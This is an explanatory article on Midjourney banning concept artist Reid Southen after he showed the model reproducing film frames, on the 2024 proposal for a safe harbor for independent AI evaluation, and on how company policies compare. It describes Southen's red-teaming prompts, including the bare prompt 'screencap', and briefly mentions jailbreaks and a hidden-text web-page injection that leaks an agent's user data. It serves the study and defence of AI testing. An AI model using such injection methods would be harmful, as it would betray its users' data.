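# Reid Southen's Midjourney Bans and the Proposal for a Safe Harbor for Independent AI Evaluation

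## How Midjourney banned Reid Southen

Reid Southen is a film concept artist in Michigan whose credits include *The Matrix Resurrections*, *Blue Beetle* and *The Hunger Games*. In December 2023 he found that Midjourney, an AI image generator, could return near-copies of frames from well-known films. He posted the results online, and Midjourney closed his account the same day. It later closed the accounts he opened to continue. His case has since become an example in a wider dispute over whether outsiders may test AI companies' products without permission. In March 2024 he and 22 other authors proposed that companies promise not to punish such testers.

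Midjourney is both a company and its image generator, which produces images from a user's written description, called a prompt. David Holz founded the company in 2021 and launched the generator in February 2022 as a bot on the chat platform Discord. Midjourney had more than $200 million in revenue in 2023 and nearly 21 million users by September 2024, according to Disney and Universal's *Complaint* (2025) in their copyright suit against the company. Subscriptions cost $10 to $120 a month.

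Southen was doing independent evaluation, which is the testing of a released AI system by people its developer neither employs nor selects. He was also red teaming, which means he deliberately tried to make the system produce outputs it should not, in order to expose its flaws. Midjourney could stop him under its terms of service, the contract that every user accepts and that the company can enforce by closing accounts or suing. AI companies usually add a usage policy, a list of permitted and forbidden uses that binds users through the terms. Midjourney's usage policy is a short set of Community Guidelines within the terms. The last guideline, titled "Banhammer", covers bans.

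### The tests

Midjourney released an early "alpha" of its version 6 model on 21 December 2023. Southen later described what followed in an interview with Luke Plunkett, published in *Disney's Big AI Lawsuit Includes Some Very Damning Images* in June 2025. Someone sent Southen a picture of the Joker that another user had made with the new model. He laid it over the matching frame from the 2019 film and found the two almost identical. He then opened an account to see what else the model would reproduce. Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University who often criticizes the AI industry, contacted him almost at once, and the two worked together into January.

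*Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem*, by Marcus and Southen, appeared in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* in January 2024 and reported three kinds of test. Southen began with brief prompts that named a film, such as *Avengers: Infinity War*, and Midjourney returned images nearly identical to shots from it. Since a user who names a film would expect images from it, he next described characters without naming them or their films. Midjourney still produced recognizable images of Darth Vader, Luke Skywalker and the Mandalorian. Last, he tried to get whole film frames without asking for any film. His final prompt was the single word "screencap" plus routine settings, and it produced images closely resembling frames from several films.

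The "screencap" result matters most for ordinary users, because they could infringe a copyright without knowing it. A user who types that word hasn't asked for a particular film, and Midjourney gave no warning that the picture might belong to someone else.

Marcus and Southen did not claim to know how often this happens. They called comparable findings in text generators "existence proofs", meaning demonstrations that something exists, which leave open how common it is. In two weeks they found hundreds of recognizable characters, but they did not publish a count of the prompts that produced none, so readers cannot calculate a rate from their figures. Southen also generated every image himself, and he was looking for copies. He told Plunkett that his prompts for *Dune* and the game *The Last of Us Part II* returned almost the same picture each time, but that is a recollection about two prompts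 and weak evidence of what a typical customer gets.

Midjourney's rules made it difficult to estimate a rate properly. A tester would need to run a large, fairly neutral set of prompts many times each, and would want software to do it. Midjourney's terms barred automated tools in 2022 and still do.

The narrower finding looks solid. Within two days of the first report, other people got similar results with other characters and in other languages, and Marcus wrote in January 2024 that Avram Piltch of the technology site Tom's Hardware had replicated the gist. Marcus and Southen also got recognizable characters out of DALL-E 3, OpenAI's image generator. Midjourney rejects their explanation that the model trained on the films and reproduces them. According to Bloomberg Government's *Disney's Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation*, the company said in its August 2025 answer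 to the studios' suit that it does not regurgitate training material and instead applies learned patterns and techniques, as an artist would.

### The bans

The first ban came around 22 December 2023. Southen told VentureBeat by email in March 2024 that it came within eight hours of his investigating and posting the results; in the 2025 interview he said twelve. The 2024 figure is probably more accurate. Marcus wrote the day after the ban that Midjourney had revoked Southen's privileges and wiped his history. On 23 December, The Decoder's *Midjourney will "find you and collect that money"* (2023) reported Southen as saying that the company had deleted images from his account, banned him and removed him from its Discord group.

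Southen opened a new account and posted more results from it, and Midjourney banned that one too. There were probably three bans in all, the number given in the *IEEE Spectrum* article's summary, Southen's email of March 2024 and his interview of June 2025. After describing the first two bans, however, Marcus and Southen add in brackets that he "created two additional accounts in order to complete this project" and lost both. That would make four bans if the new account isn't one of those two, but the wording is probably just loose.

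Midjourney did not refund any of Southen's fees. He said he had spent "approaching $300" in total, which suggests he was paying for more expensive plans or extra processing time, since the cheapest plan costs $10 a month. He told Plunkett that the company never gave him a reason. He said that months later, instead of a refund, Holz offered him $100 to read books about an AI utopia.

Nearly all of this rests on the word of Southen and his co-author. No report has Midjourney disputing any of it.

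### Midjourney's terms, before and after

Midjourney added a clause to its terms on 23 December 2023, according to Open Terms Archive's *Memo copywriting*, a guide for people who write up changes in companies' terms. The clause forbids customers to "try to violate" other people's intellectual property rights, and those who do risk legal action or a permanent ban. Midjourney first banned Southen before that date, so it cannot have based that ban on the clause.

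Southen and Marcus saw the clause as a response to their work, and its date is consistent with that. One small reason for doubt is that Midjourney was already revising its terms that week. Open Terms Archive also logged a change to the same document on 21 December, about free trials and subscription plans.

They also objected that the clause "might be interpreted as discouraging or even precluding" red teaming. The clause does not contain the word "research", and whether it covers red teaming depends on the word "try". A tester who makes a near-copy of a film frame to show that the model can do it is not obviously trying to violate anyone's rights, and United States law leaves some room for copying in criticism and commentary. But a moderator who sees an account produce one Marvel frame after another cannot tell the tester's purpose from the prompts, and the clause contains no exception that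 a tester could cite.

In another passage, which drew more attention at the time, Midjourney warned that if a user knowingly infringed someone's rights and this cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". This warning was already in the terms of 28 August 2022, sixteen months before Southen's tests. Chris Heidorn had archived those terms in full, but The Decoder presented the warning on 26 December as new language added after the complaints about version 6. Southen's complaint to VentureBeat that Midjourney had changed its terms to pass the blame to users is therefore only partly right. Users already carried the cost of knowing infringement, and Midjourney added an outright prohibition, with a ban as the penalty.

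The warning has since gone. Midjourney's *Terms of Service* (2026) took effect on 27 May 2026, and the tracking site behind ConductAtlas' *Midjourney Terms of Service* recorded that version as still in place on 21 October. Set beside Heidorn's copy, it looks like this:

| Subject | August 2022 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bans | At any time, for any reason | The same |
| Accounts | One per user | The same |
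| Refund after a ban | None for the current period | The same |
| Intellectual property | No general prohibition | The December 2023 clause, unchanged |
| Who pays if a rights holder sues | The user, for knowing infringement | The user, for any third-party claim arising from their use |
| Competitors | No "competitive research" | No developing or offering of competing products |
| Exception for research or testing | None | None |

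Midjourney's current terms are milder in tone but worse for users. Under the old warning, Midjourney would pursue only people who infringed knowingly. The current indemnity (a promise to cover someone else's losses) has no such limit, so on its face it applies even to a customer who types "screencap" and unknowingly publishes a film frame. The only change that favors testers is a narrower rule on competitors, which would not have helped Southen because he was not building a rival product.

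### The charge of retaliation

Marcus was the first to claim that Midjourney had "retaliated". He wrote this the day after the ban, which he took as a sign of "consciousness of guilt". In *IEEE Spectrum*, he and Southen wrote more cautiously that the company "apparently sought to suppress our findings".

Southen lost his account and his images within hours of posting. This timing is the best evidence offered that Midjourney banned him for publishing. But if Midjourney simply bans people it catches copying films, publishing would also have brought Southen to its attention, so a ban within hours is about what one would expect in either case.

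Midjourney's written rules do little to explain Southen's first ban. The company could have regarded him as a deliberate infringer, and its terms did warn against knowing infringement, but the penalty they gave was financial. The 2022 guidelines contain nothing about prompting for film characters. The closest rule prohibits publicly reposting other people's creations without permission, which seems to refer to other users' images. The rules explain the later bans better, because the new clause was probably in force by then and signing up again after a ban is evasion, whether or not the original ban was justified.

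Southen was not the only person making these pictures. The Decoder credited a near-copy of the Joker to a user named Vitor de Lucca, and its own writer produced Gandalf with the same sort of prompt, yet the article mentions a ban only for Southen. The complaint by Disney and Universal reproduces years of Reddit posts in which people show off Midjourney's versions of Darth Vader, Deadpool and the Minions, along with pages of such images from the company's public gallery. Midjourney's terms by then allowed it to cut off repeat infringers, a provision the studios dismissed as "lip service". The studios have an interest in saying so because they are suing the company, and much of their evidence dates from after 2023. Still, if Midjourney had banned everyone who made pictures of Darth Vader, it would have had to close a great many accounts. Southen differed from the other users in that he was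 publicly accusing the company of illegal copying.

Two other episodes offer limited evidence of how Midjourney treats users who speak in public. In May 2023 a moderator sent a user named St. Pierre a message objecting to his tweets, including a joke about access to version 6. Staff were evidently reading what users posted elsewhere. PetaPixel's *Midjourney's 'Insane' Response to User's Joke About Access to v6* (2023) reported that Holz, the head of the company, called the message "obviously inappropriate" and said he had changed the rules to bar moderators from sending such messages. In the other episode, Tim Boucher accidentally found a way around Midjourney's rules while making images of a "dystopian resort". He told the Daily Dot that the company permanently deleted his account less than 24 hours after an article about it appeared. He asked for a refund and a reason, but had received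 neither when The Debrief published its report. His experience closely resembles Southen's and is ambiguous in the same way, because his images had broken the rules.

The Decoder noted on 23 December 2023 that Midjourney had yet to respond to the criticism, and Southen still had no explanation for the bans in June 2025. His public posts probably prompted the first ban. Only Midjourney's internal records could show whether someone there wanted to suppress the findings or just wanted to be rid of a hostile customer who was flaunting film stills.

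The answer would make no difference under the contract, because Midjourney had reserved the right to ban anyone for any reason, including to silence a critic. Someone banned today in the same circumstances would have to take any dispute to arbitration within a year, and could recover at most what they had paid Midjourney in the twelve months before the claim. For Southen, that would have been less than $300.

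## The March 2024 proposal and whether it would have protected Southen

On 5 March 2024, about ten weeks after the first ban, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed that AI companies make two promises to people who test their products in good faith. The legal safe harbor is a promise not to sue them, and the technical safe harbor is a promise not to suspend or restrict their accounts. Both cover only testers who follow the company's vulnerability disclosure policy, which sets out how outsiders may test its systems and when they may publish what they find. There is no report that Midjourney sued Southen, so the promise about accounts matters most in his case.

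Southen is the fourteenth of the paper's 23 authors and the only one without an affiliation. The others came from eleven universities and two nonprofits. In July 2024 Longpre and colleagues presented the paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, with the same 23 names and a revised abstract. In March they had asked companies to commit to "indemnifying" safety research, which would normally mean covering a researcher's losses. In July they changed the word to "protecting", which is more accurate because neither of the proposed promises involves money.

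Two of Southen's coauthors on the proposal, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, had publicly disagreed with him in January 2024. In *Generative AI's end-run around copyright won't be resolved by the courts*, a post on their blog Normal Tech, they argued that near-copies in AI output were "easily fixable" and a distraction from the larger harm of training on artists' work without paying them. They said a filter could check each image and block copyrighted characters before the user saw them. As evidence, they pointed out that ChatGPT had recognized the characters in nine of the Midjourney images that Marcus and Southen had published.

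A day later Marcus replied, in *No, multimodal ChatGPT is not going to "trivially" solve Generative AI's copyright problems*, that he and Southen had chosen those nine images because they were famous. Southen had since spent 45 minutes giving ChatGPT harder images, and it did poorly on several, including his own artwork for the film *Jupiter Ascending*. The test was small, but it was enough to show that a reliable filter would not be trivial to build. Narayanan and Kapoor evidently didn't need to share Southen's view of copyright to think he should have been free to run his tests.

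### The evidence

Longpre and colleagues knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public interest research, "with Midjourney being the most prolific". They give no numbers and withhold details of most cases to keep the researchers anonymous. They describe only Southen's case, calling him "an artist" without mentioning at that point that he is a coauthor.

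The rest of their evidence on researchers' experiences comes from informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues. Some researchers feared losing accounts they needed for other work. Some chose milder tests, such as text instead of images, or shared their findings only with close contacts. There was also a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped people get into its research programs. Longpre (2024) added in an October talk, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, that people might worry about their chances of getting a job at the companies.

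The paper calls this an imperfect sample because it leaves out people who were too afraid to do the research at all. The sample cannot show how common the problem is. The paper also acknowledges that OpenAI, whose models attract much of this research, often enforced its rules loosely.

Southen's case is stronger evidence than the anonymous ones because anyone can look at his prompts and images, compare the dates with Midjourney's terms, and see that other people got similar results. Midjourney also knows whose case it is and could dispute it. Readers can't tell whether an anonymous researcher who was suspended was testing carefully or doing something the company had good reason to stop. But Southen's is a single case, from the company the authors considered the worst offender, so it is weak evidence about the other three. The authors also overstate part of it when they write that Midjourney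 changed its terms to penalize "such research", which the new clause does not mention.

### The legal safe harbor

The idea came from research on social media. In January 2022 Alex Abdo and four coauthors, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, proposed a US law in *A Safe Harbor for Platform Research*. One of their examples was a dispute between Facebook and two researchers at New York University, whose browser plug-in let volunteers share the ads they saw. In 2020 Facebook demanded that the researchers stop. When they refused, it suspended their accounts.

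The Knight proposal would have shielded such projects from lawsuits and prosecution if they informed the public, protected users' privacy and did not burden the platform. Anyone could have relied on it, with or without credentials, because much useful research comes from people who have none and because "researcher" is hard to define. But the draft bill would not have stopped Facebook from closing the accounts. Longpre and colleagues added the protection Southen needed, a promise not to close accounts.

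Their legal promise deals mainly with two US statutes. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it unlawful to obtain information by accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding authorized access. Companies can sue under it, and prosecutors can bring charges. For testers, the main uncertainty is whether breaking a website's terms of service violates the act. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a person who is allowed to access information does not violate the act by accessing it for a forbidden purpose. The court left open whether a contract can limit what a person is allowed to access, or only a technical barrier can.

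That uncertainty remains. In March 2026 a federal judge found that Amazon would probably win a claim under the Act against Perplexity, according to the law firm Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). Perplexity's AI agent had been shopping in customers' Amazon accounts without identifying itself, although Amazon's terms required it to. The ruling was preliminary, and an agent acting inside other people's accounts is very different from an artist typing prompts into his own. Southen paid for his first account and used it in the ordinary way. His later accounts were riskier because Midjourney had already banned him, and Abdo and his coauthors thought it unclear how the Act applies once a platform has expressly revoked someone's access.

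The other statute is Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which prohibits bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. It could matter to a tester who bypasses a system's safeguards. It seems less relevant to Southen, who typed short, ordinary prompts and did not report having to bypass any safeguards.

If a company adopted the legal safe harbor, it would promise not to threaten or bring any legal action against a good-faith researcher who followed its disclosure policy. Four more specific commitments come with this:

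- The company will not bring a claim under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act for getting around its technical protections.
- It will treat the research as authorized under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and similar state laws.
- It will waive any terms that would prohibit the research, but only for that purpose.
- If someone else sues the researcher, it will take steps to make known that the research was in good faith.

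The last two leave a gap for anyone testing for copyright problems. Film studios are the most likely to sue over a copied film frame, and Midjourney cannot promise anything on their behalf; it could only vouch for the tester. The proposed waiver might also not cover the indemnity in Midjourney's current terms, because a duty to pay is not a prohibition on research.

A promise not to sue also offers limited protection when the company is the one being sued. In early 2024 OpenAI tried to have parts of *The New York Times*' copyright suit dismissed by calling the newspaper's testing of ChatGPT "hacking". The *Times* had been looking for copies of its articles, much as Southen had looked for copies of films. OpenAI made the accusation in its own defense, so a promise not to bring legal action would not clearly have ruled it out.

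Longpre and colleagues consider it most important that the company not have sole discretion to decide who is acting in good faith. They would leave that question to a court afterwards. Meta and Anthropic had both reserved that discretion in their existing protections for security research. In Southen's case, it would have let Midjourney judge the good faith of a man who was publicly accusing it of copying films. The model wording that Longpre and colleagues offer companies omits this limit on company discretion, so a company could adopt the text word for word and still reserve the final decision for itself elsewhere in its policy.

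No company can promise that prosecutors will not charge a tester. The Department of Justice announced in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research, but its definition covers only testing for security flaws. Longpre and colleagues extend the definition to any unwanted behavior that a company's usage policy normally prohibits, and they list copyright infringement among the risks that outsiders should be able to examine. Southen's subject therefore fell within their proposal, though probably not within the government's policy.

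### The technical safe harbor

The promise about accounts is weaker. A company would make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalize accounts used for good-faith research, again provided the researcher followed its disclosure policy. It would not restrict research for being against its interests. It would run an access program with independent and timely review of proposals, offer a transparent appeal to anyone whose account it restricted, and reinstate accounts it found it had wrongly penalized. Eight of the authors explain in a summary for the Knight First Amendment Institute, which has the same title as the paper, that the protection should also cover lesser measures such as rate limiting, which caps how often someone can use a system.

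"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" suggests two ways to separate researchers from people who only claim to be researchers. In the first, trusted outside bodies such as universities and nonprofits approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse. The University of Michigan played a similar role in giving researchers access to Meta's social media data. The paper notes that a company could accept only a few partners and leave out those that criticize it. The second way is to review suspensions after they happen, ideally with an independent reviewer.

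An appendix to the paper sketches a procedure that combines the two:

1. The researcher registers a plan in advance, giving an institution, evidence of belonging to it, the topics, a timeline, and any subjects that would break the usage policy.
2. If the company's systems flag the account, staff look for a registered plan. If there is none, the company can suspend the account.
3. If there is a plan, staff check three things: whether the researcher belongs to a recognized institution, whether the violations match the plan, and whether there is evidence of a breach of the disclosure policy, such as publishing a flaw without advance notice.
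4. A company that still has concerns after all this can suspend the account anyway, but it then contacts the institution and gives its reasons.
5. The researcher can appeal, ideally to an impartial reviewer and on a fair timeline, for which the authors suggest 30 days.

### Southen's case under the proposal

Southen would have failed this procedure at almost every point. The table shows what he did and how much difference a sponsoring institution would have made.

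| Condition | Southen in December 2023 | With a sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| Recognized institution | None | Met |
| Plan registered in advance | None | Met, if he registered before testing |
| Prompt report to the company | None mentioned in any account of the case | Still up to him |
| Details kept confidential, usually for 90 days | Posted results within hours | Still up to him |

The missing plan alone would have allowed Midjourney to suspend Southen at the second step, without considering whether he was acting in good faith. The appendix offers little to an artist working alone, although VentureBeat reported the proposal as one for "researchers, journalists and artists".

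Southen might have found a sponsor easily. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, is one of the proposal's examples of an acceptable institution, and one of Southen's coauthors worked there. Marcus might have provided a university connection through his emeritus post, at least for the later accounts. But Southen had not planned his tests, so registration would have worked only if he had stopped after the first few images and filed a plan before continuing.

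He would also have had to wait before making his findings public. If he had reported the problem to Midjourney on 22 December 2023, a 90-day wait would have lasted until 21 March 2024, well after his January article with Marcus and more than two weeks after the safe harbor paper, which describes what he found.

Such a delay is usually meant to give a company time to repair a flaw before attackers learn of it. That reason is weak here because other users were already posting similar pictures, and customers who might infringe by accident would have benefited from hearing about the problem quickly. If Narayanan and Kapoor were right about filters, 90 days might have been enough for a repair. But Marcus and Southen thought the cleanest solution was to retrain the model without the copyrighted material, which would be expensive and which Midjourney had shown no sign of planning. They also expected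 the company to block the "screencap" prompt immediately. A private report would have let it do that before anyone else could check the result.

It is also unclear whom Southen would have told. Midjourney had no program for rewarding people who report flaws, and Longpre said in his talk that researchers often don't know whom to contact and that academics want to post on Twitter before someone else publishes. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, still describes "significant gaps" in disclosure arrangements.

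The broader promises would have been more useful to Southen than the appendix. They do not mention institutions, and the promise of an appeal applies whenever a company restricts an account for alleged misuse. He could have asked for a review, and a transparent one should have given him the explanation he never got. It might also have shown whether Midjourney banned him for copying films or for talking about it. It is doubtful that he would have got the account back, since reinstatement depends on good-faith research under the disclosure policy and he had published immediately.

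However, a formal appeals process may not help much in practice. Longpre and colleagues credit Midjourney with an appeals process in their comparison of company policies, yet they cite Southen's case as an example of suspension without "an opportunity to appeal". They do not explain the discrepancy. Perhaps the process existed but did not help him.

Even a successful appeal would not have made up his losses, because the proposed promises do not mention refunds or deleted images. If Midjourney made these promises and then broke them, the limits on claims in its current terms would still apply unless the company changed those too.

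Later wording moved further from Southen's situation. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief by six of the same authors, restates the proposal with a technical safe harbor that protects "vetted researchers". The brief still suggests reviewing unfair suspensions afterwards, but its wording does not readily suggest an artist whom nobody has vetted.

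### The misuse objection

The proposal's protection is narrow because a person who wants an AI system to produce malware or abusive images can claim to be testing it. In 2018, the Knight First Amendment Institute asked Facebook to make an exception in its terms for public-interest research. Facebook considered the request for months and then refused on similar grounds, saying it could not tell good-faith uses of researchers' tools from bad-faith ones.

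Longpre and colleagues reply, following Abdo and his coauthors, that the protection depends on what a person did, which others can judge afterwards. Someone who broke the law, harmed users or ignored the disclosure rules would lose it, even if they sincerely claimed to be doing research. Malicious users would therefore be no better off than before. Longpre calls the conditions "verifiable", and some of them are, since a company can check whether it received a report and when the researcher published.

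This answer works well for lawsuits, which come after the conduct anyway, so a company loses little by promising not to sue people who turn out to have behaved well. It works less well for accounts, because companies suspend them partly to stop harm while it is happening, and a review a month later cannot take back instructions that a model has already given. Longpre and colleagues accept that an exemption from moderation may need review in advance, which is the reason for the requirement of an institution. They also write that the counterarguments deserve "more robust engagement" and that the trade-offs need more empirical study.

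The requirement looks stricter than the danger justifies for Southen's kind of testing. Someone who falsely claimed to be doing research could have made more pictures of Darth Vader, which many Midjourney customers were already doing. The appendix sets the same test for a person looking for film frames as for one looking for weapons instructions, though a company could reasonably ask much less of the first.

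## The open letter and how AI companies responded

Longpre and colleagues released their paper with an open letter asking AI companies to protect good-faith research on their models. Lucas Mearian reported that the letter went to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. DailyAI's *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations* (2024) also listed Midjourney among its intended recipients.

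The letter's signatories asked for much the same promise about lawsuits as the paper did, but their request about accounts was narrower. They wanted independent reviewers to judge researchers' applications to test a system, which would protect researchers who followed the rules from suspension. The paper also proposed appeals for people whose accounts a company had already restricted. Southen did not apply to anyone before he tested Midjourney, so an appeal was the proposal most likely to help him.

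On 7 March 2024, DailyAI reported that the open letter had over 100 signatures. Mearian reported more than 150, and ETCentric's *Researchers Call for Safe Harbor for the Evaluation of AI Tools* reported more than 300, both presumably that spring. By 28 June the total had passed 350, according to *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, a memo by Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) for the Federation of American Scientists. Longpre still put it at about 350 in October, which suggests that few people signed after June. The signers included computer scientists, the journalist Julia Angwin, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament.

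The letter asked for voluntary promises, which some supporters saw as a first step. A member of the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance (ARVA), a group that works on flaws in AI systems, co-wrote the paper. In *ARVA Announces Support for Open Letter on Voluntary Safe Harbor Protections*, Blili-Hamelin, Anderson and colleagues argued that companies that take reports from outsiders learn how to turn them into fixes, and that this could lead to deeper changes.

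Southen told VentureBeat that the behavior he had found in Midjourney "is exactly why independent evaluation and red teaming should be permitted", because the companies had "shown they won't do it themselves, to the detriment of rights owners everywhere".

That claim is too strong for the whole industry, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all arranged red teaming of their own models, although outsiders could rarely reproduce the results. It fits Midjourney better. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on how much they made public. Midjourney was the only one that had published no evaluation of what its model could do, and it scored zero on risks and on measures to reduce them. It may have run tests and kept the results private. As Wan and colleagues point out, reporting risks may make lawsuits more likely, and a company that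 found film frames in its output would have had an obvious reason not to disclose them.

### What seven companies offered in early 2024

In July 2023, leading AI companies had promised the White House that they would encourage outsiders to find and report flaws. Almost a year later, few had kept the promise, according to the memo for the Federation of American Scientists. Some paid for reports of security flaws, but few gave concrete protection to researchers who tested for other problems.

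Longpre and colleagues had compared the policies of seven developers for their March paper. The table shows the parts of those policies that matter most to a tester in Southen's position. A bug bounty is a program that pays outsiders to report flaws.

| Company | Legal safe harbor | Bug bounty | Appeals process |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Partial: security and some research on models | Yes | Yes |
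| Anthropic | Partial: security only, at its sole discretion | No | No |
| Meta | Partial: security and privacy, at its sole discretion | Yes | No |
| Cohere | Partial: permission for stress testing, with conditions | No | No |
| Google | None | Yes | No |
| Inflection | None | No | Yes |
| Midjourney | None | No | Yes |

Midjourney also had no researcher access program and did not explain how it enforced its rules. It received credit only for its appeals process. The entry for Google is doubtful, because the paper elsewhere lists Google among companies with safe harbors for security research. Such a safe harbor would not have covered copied images in any case.

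Meta came closer to Southen's subject than the label "security and privacy" suggests, because it asked for reports of ways to make its Llama 2 language model "leak or extract training data". A near-copy of a film frame is arguably leaked training data, so a person who found something similar in a Meta model could at least have argued for protection. But Meta alone decided who was acting in good faith. Its Llama 2 license also ended if someone used the model's output in intellectual property litigation, a term poorly suited to research into copying. However, Meta let people download Llama 2 and run it on their own computers, so it could not shut a tester out by closing an account.

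The usage policy of Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, allowed "intentional stress testing" and adversarial attacks, meaning deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave, though the company made no promise about lawsuits. Testers had to report any forbidden output immediately and could use it only to document the results responsibly. This may have been more useful to an independent tester than a formal safe harbor for security research, because a company can't easily ban someone for a test its usage policy permits. The clause also did not mention universities or a waiting period before publication. Southen would still have broken it by posting without reporting to the company, but he could have complied by sending one email.

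### OpenAI's change of wording

Longpre and colleagues credit only OpenAI with changing its policy because of their proposal. They showed OpenAI an early draft. In late January 2024, about a month after Midjourney first banned Southen, OpenAI extended its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research".

This was a change in OpenAI's position. When the company launched its bug bounty in April 2023, it excluded problems with the behavior of its models. SiliconANGLE (2023) quoted Bugcrowd, which hosted the program, as explaining that such problems "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". That is a fair reason for not paying a bounty, since a company could receive thousands of reports of the same weakness and have no quick fix, but it is a much weaker reason for keeping the right to sue the people who send the reports. The 2024 wording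 protected some research that the bounty did not pay for.

The authors considered this the closest thing to a full legal safe harbor at any of the seven companies, but wrote that it was unclear which activities it protected. The word "academic" is clearly a problem for Southen, who had no university affiliation. He might have relied on "model vulnerability research" instead, but people in computer security often use "vulnerability" for a weakness that an attacker can exploit, which doesn't describe a model that copies films for ordinary customers very well. The authors had also emailed OpenAI to ask how its usage policy exempted research, and received no reply.

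At most, OpenAI had extended a promise about legal action, and it did not promise to leave researchers' accounts open. If Midjourney had used the same wording in December 2023, it could still have banned Southen.

Kapoor told VentureBeat in March that most of the companies the authors had contacted were willing to talk, and that most were still looking at the proposal. He did not think any had firmly committed to introducing the safe harbor, but he took OpenAI's new wording as evidence that companies might accept part of the proposal.

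There is little sign that the companies went much further that year. In his October 2024 talk, Longpre said that people who test AI systems had "very little to no legal protections, voluntary or otherwise". The 2025 policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI found that none of the seven leading developers it assessed offered comprehensive protection for outside research. Both judgments come from campaigners for the safe harbor, though anyone could check them against the companies' published policies.

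### Company policies in late 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic now have detailed public rules for people who report flaws, while Midjourney has its terms of service. The table compares the three companies on the points that would decide a case like Southen's.

| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic | Midjourney |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it promise not to sue? | Not in its disclosure policy, which refers to separate bounty rules | Yes, for security research | No |
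| Does it promise not to suspend accounts? | Not in its disclosure policy | No | No, it may ban anyone for any reason |
| Who judges good faith? | Not stated in its disclosure policy | Anthropic alone | Its terms have no such test |
| Do copied images count as a flaw? | Possibly, case by case | Outside the program | Its terms forbid trying to infringe |
| Can someone without an institution take part? | Yes, by applying | Yes | There is no program to join |

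Anthropic adopted its current policy on 7 May 2026, when it merged its disclosure program into a bug bounty on HackerOne, a platform where companies receive reports from outside testers. Anthropic promises not to take legal action over research that follows the policy and that, in its "sole determination", was done in good faith. It will generally presume good faith if researchers keep to its rules. But Longpre and colleagues most wanted companies to give up this discretion, and Anthropic has kept it for more than two years since they objected.

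The bounty covers flaws in Anthropic's infrastructure and code. It excludes problems with the content of a model's responses, including jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. The program it replaced also excluded "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models" (Anthropic, 2026). In both versions, Anthropic asks people to email it about such problems, but its promise not to sue does not clearly cover the people who find them.

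Anthropic has also invited outsiders to look for jailbreaks under a separate bounty. According to HackerOne's *Anthropic Expands Their Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, the company asked experienced AI security researchers, and people with proven skill at finding jailbreaks, to apply for an invitation by 16 August 2024. A film artist such as Southen would probably not have met these criteria.

The 2026 policy would accept Southen but exclude the subject he studied. Participants need a HackerOne email address and must not be under US sanctions, but they do not need a university or an employer. The publication rule would have been a bigger obstacle, because researchers must keep a flaw secret until Anthropic confirms in writing that they may disclose it, and the policy sets no deadline for that confirmation. The March 2024 proposal would have limited the wait to 90 days.

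OpenAI's position is less clear. The disclosure policy on its website welcomes "hackers acting in good faith" but contains no promise about lawsuits or accounts. It refers readers to the company's bug bounty page for detailed rules, so it does not settle whether the wording of January 2024 still applies. OpenAI's separate policy on cataloging security flaws excludes model behavior and directs people with safety concerns to other channels.

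In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) launched one of those channels, a public Safety Bug Bounty for problems that are not ordinary security flaws. It covers three groups of problems. One concerns AI agents, such as hidden text on a web page that tricks an agent into leaking its user's data. Such an attack must work at least half the time to qualify. The other two are leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information and weaknesses in its account controls, including ways to evade a ban. Jailbreaks are out of scope, and so are general ways around the content rules that have no demonstrable effect on safety or abuse.

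Copied images are not on the list, but OpenAI may reward other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". Southen could have made a reasonable case that copied images qualify. A customer who publishes a film frame without recognizing it may face a copyright claim, and blocking the prompt "screencap" is a discrete step. His broader finding would have had a weaker case, because he and Marcus thought the model should be retrained. The requirement for discrete steps resembles the reason Bugcrowd gave in 2023 for excluding model problems altogether.

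A place in a bounty program also does not guarantee protection. In its announcement, OpenAI explains which reports it may reward but does not promise to leave a tester's account open.

Midjourney seems to have made no changes. Wan and colleagues gave it zero on all seven of their indicators for monitoring a model after release. These include whether a company publishes its policy on legal action against good-faith outside evaluators, has a bug bounty for its AI, and has a process for reporting flaws. The researchers sent every company its draft scores and gave it a week to respond. Five of the index's eight authors had also worked on the safe harbor proposal, but a zero on indicators like these leaves little room for bias. The terms Midjourney adopted in May 2026 still contain no exception for research.

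Google met three of the index's seven indicators and Meta met two, but these totals do not show whether either company had published a policy on legal action. The index measures disclosure, so a company could meet that indicator with a policy that protected hardly anyone. Cohere declined to take part, so the index does not show whether the company still permits stress testing.

Companies have been more willing to pay for outside research than to protect it without conditions. Five of the 13 companies, including Anthropic, Google and Meta, told Wan and colleagues or the public that they gave outside researchers free credits to use their models. Credits would have spared Southen some of his expenses. But the company decides who gets credits, and Southen was useful as a tester partly because Midjourney had no say in choosing him.

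### HackerOne's safe harbor for AI research

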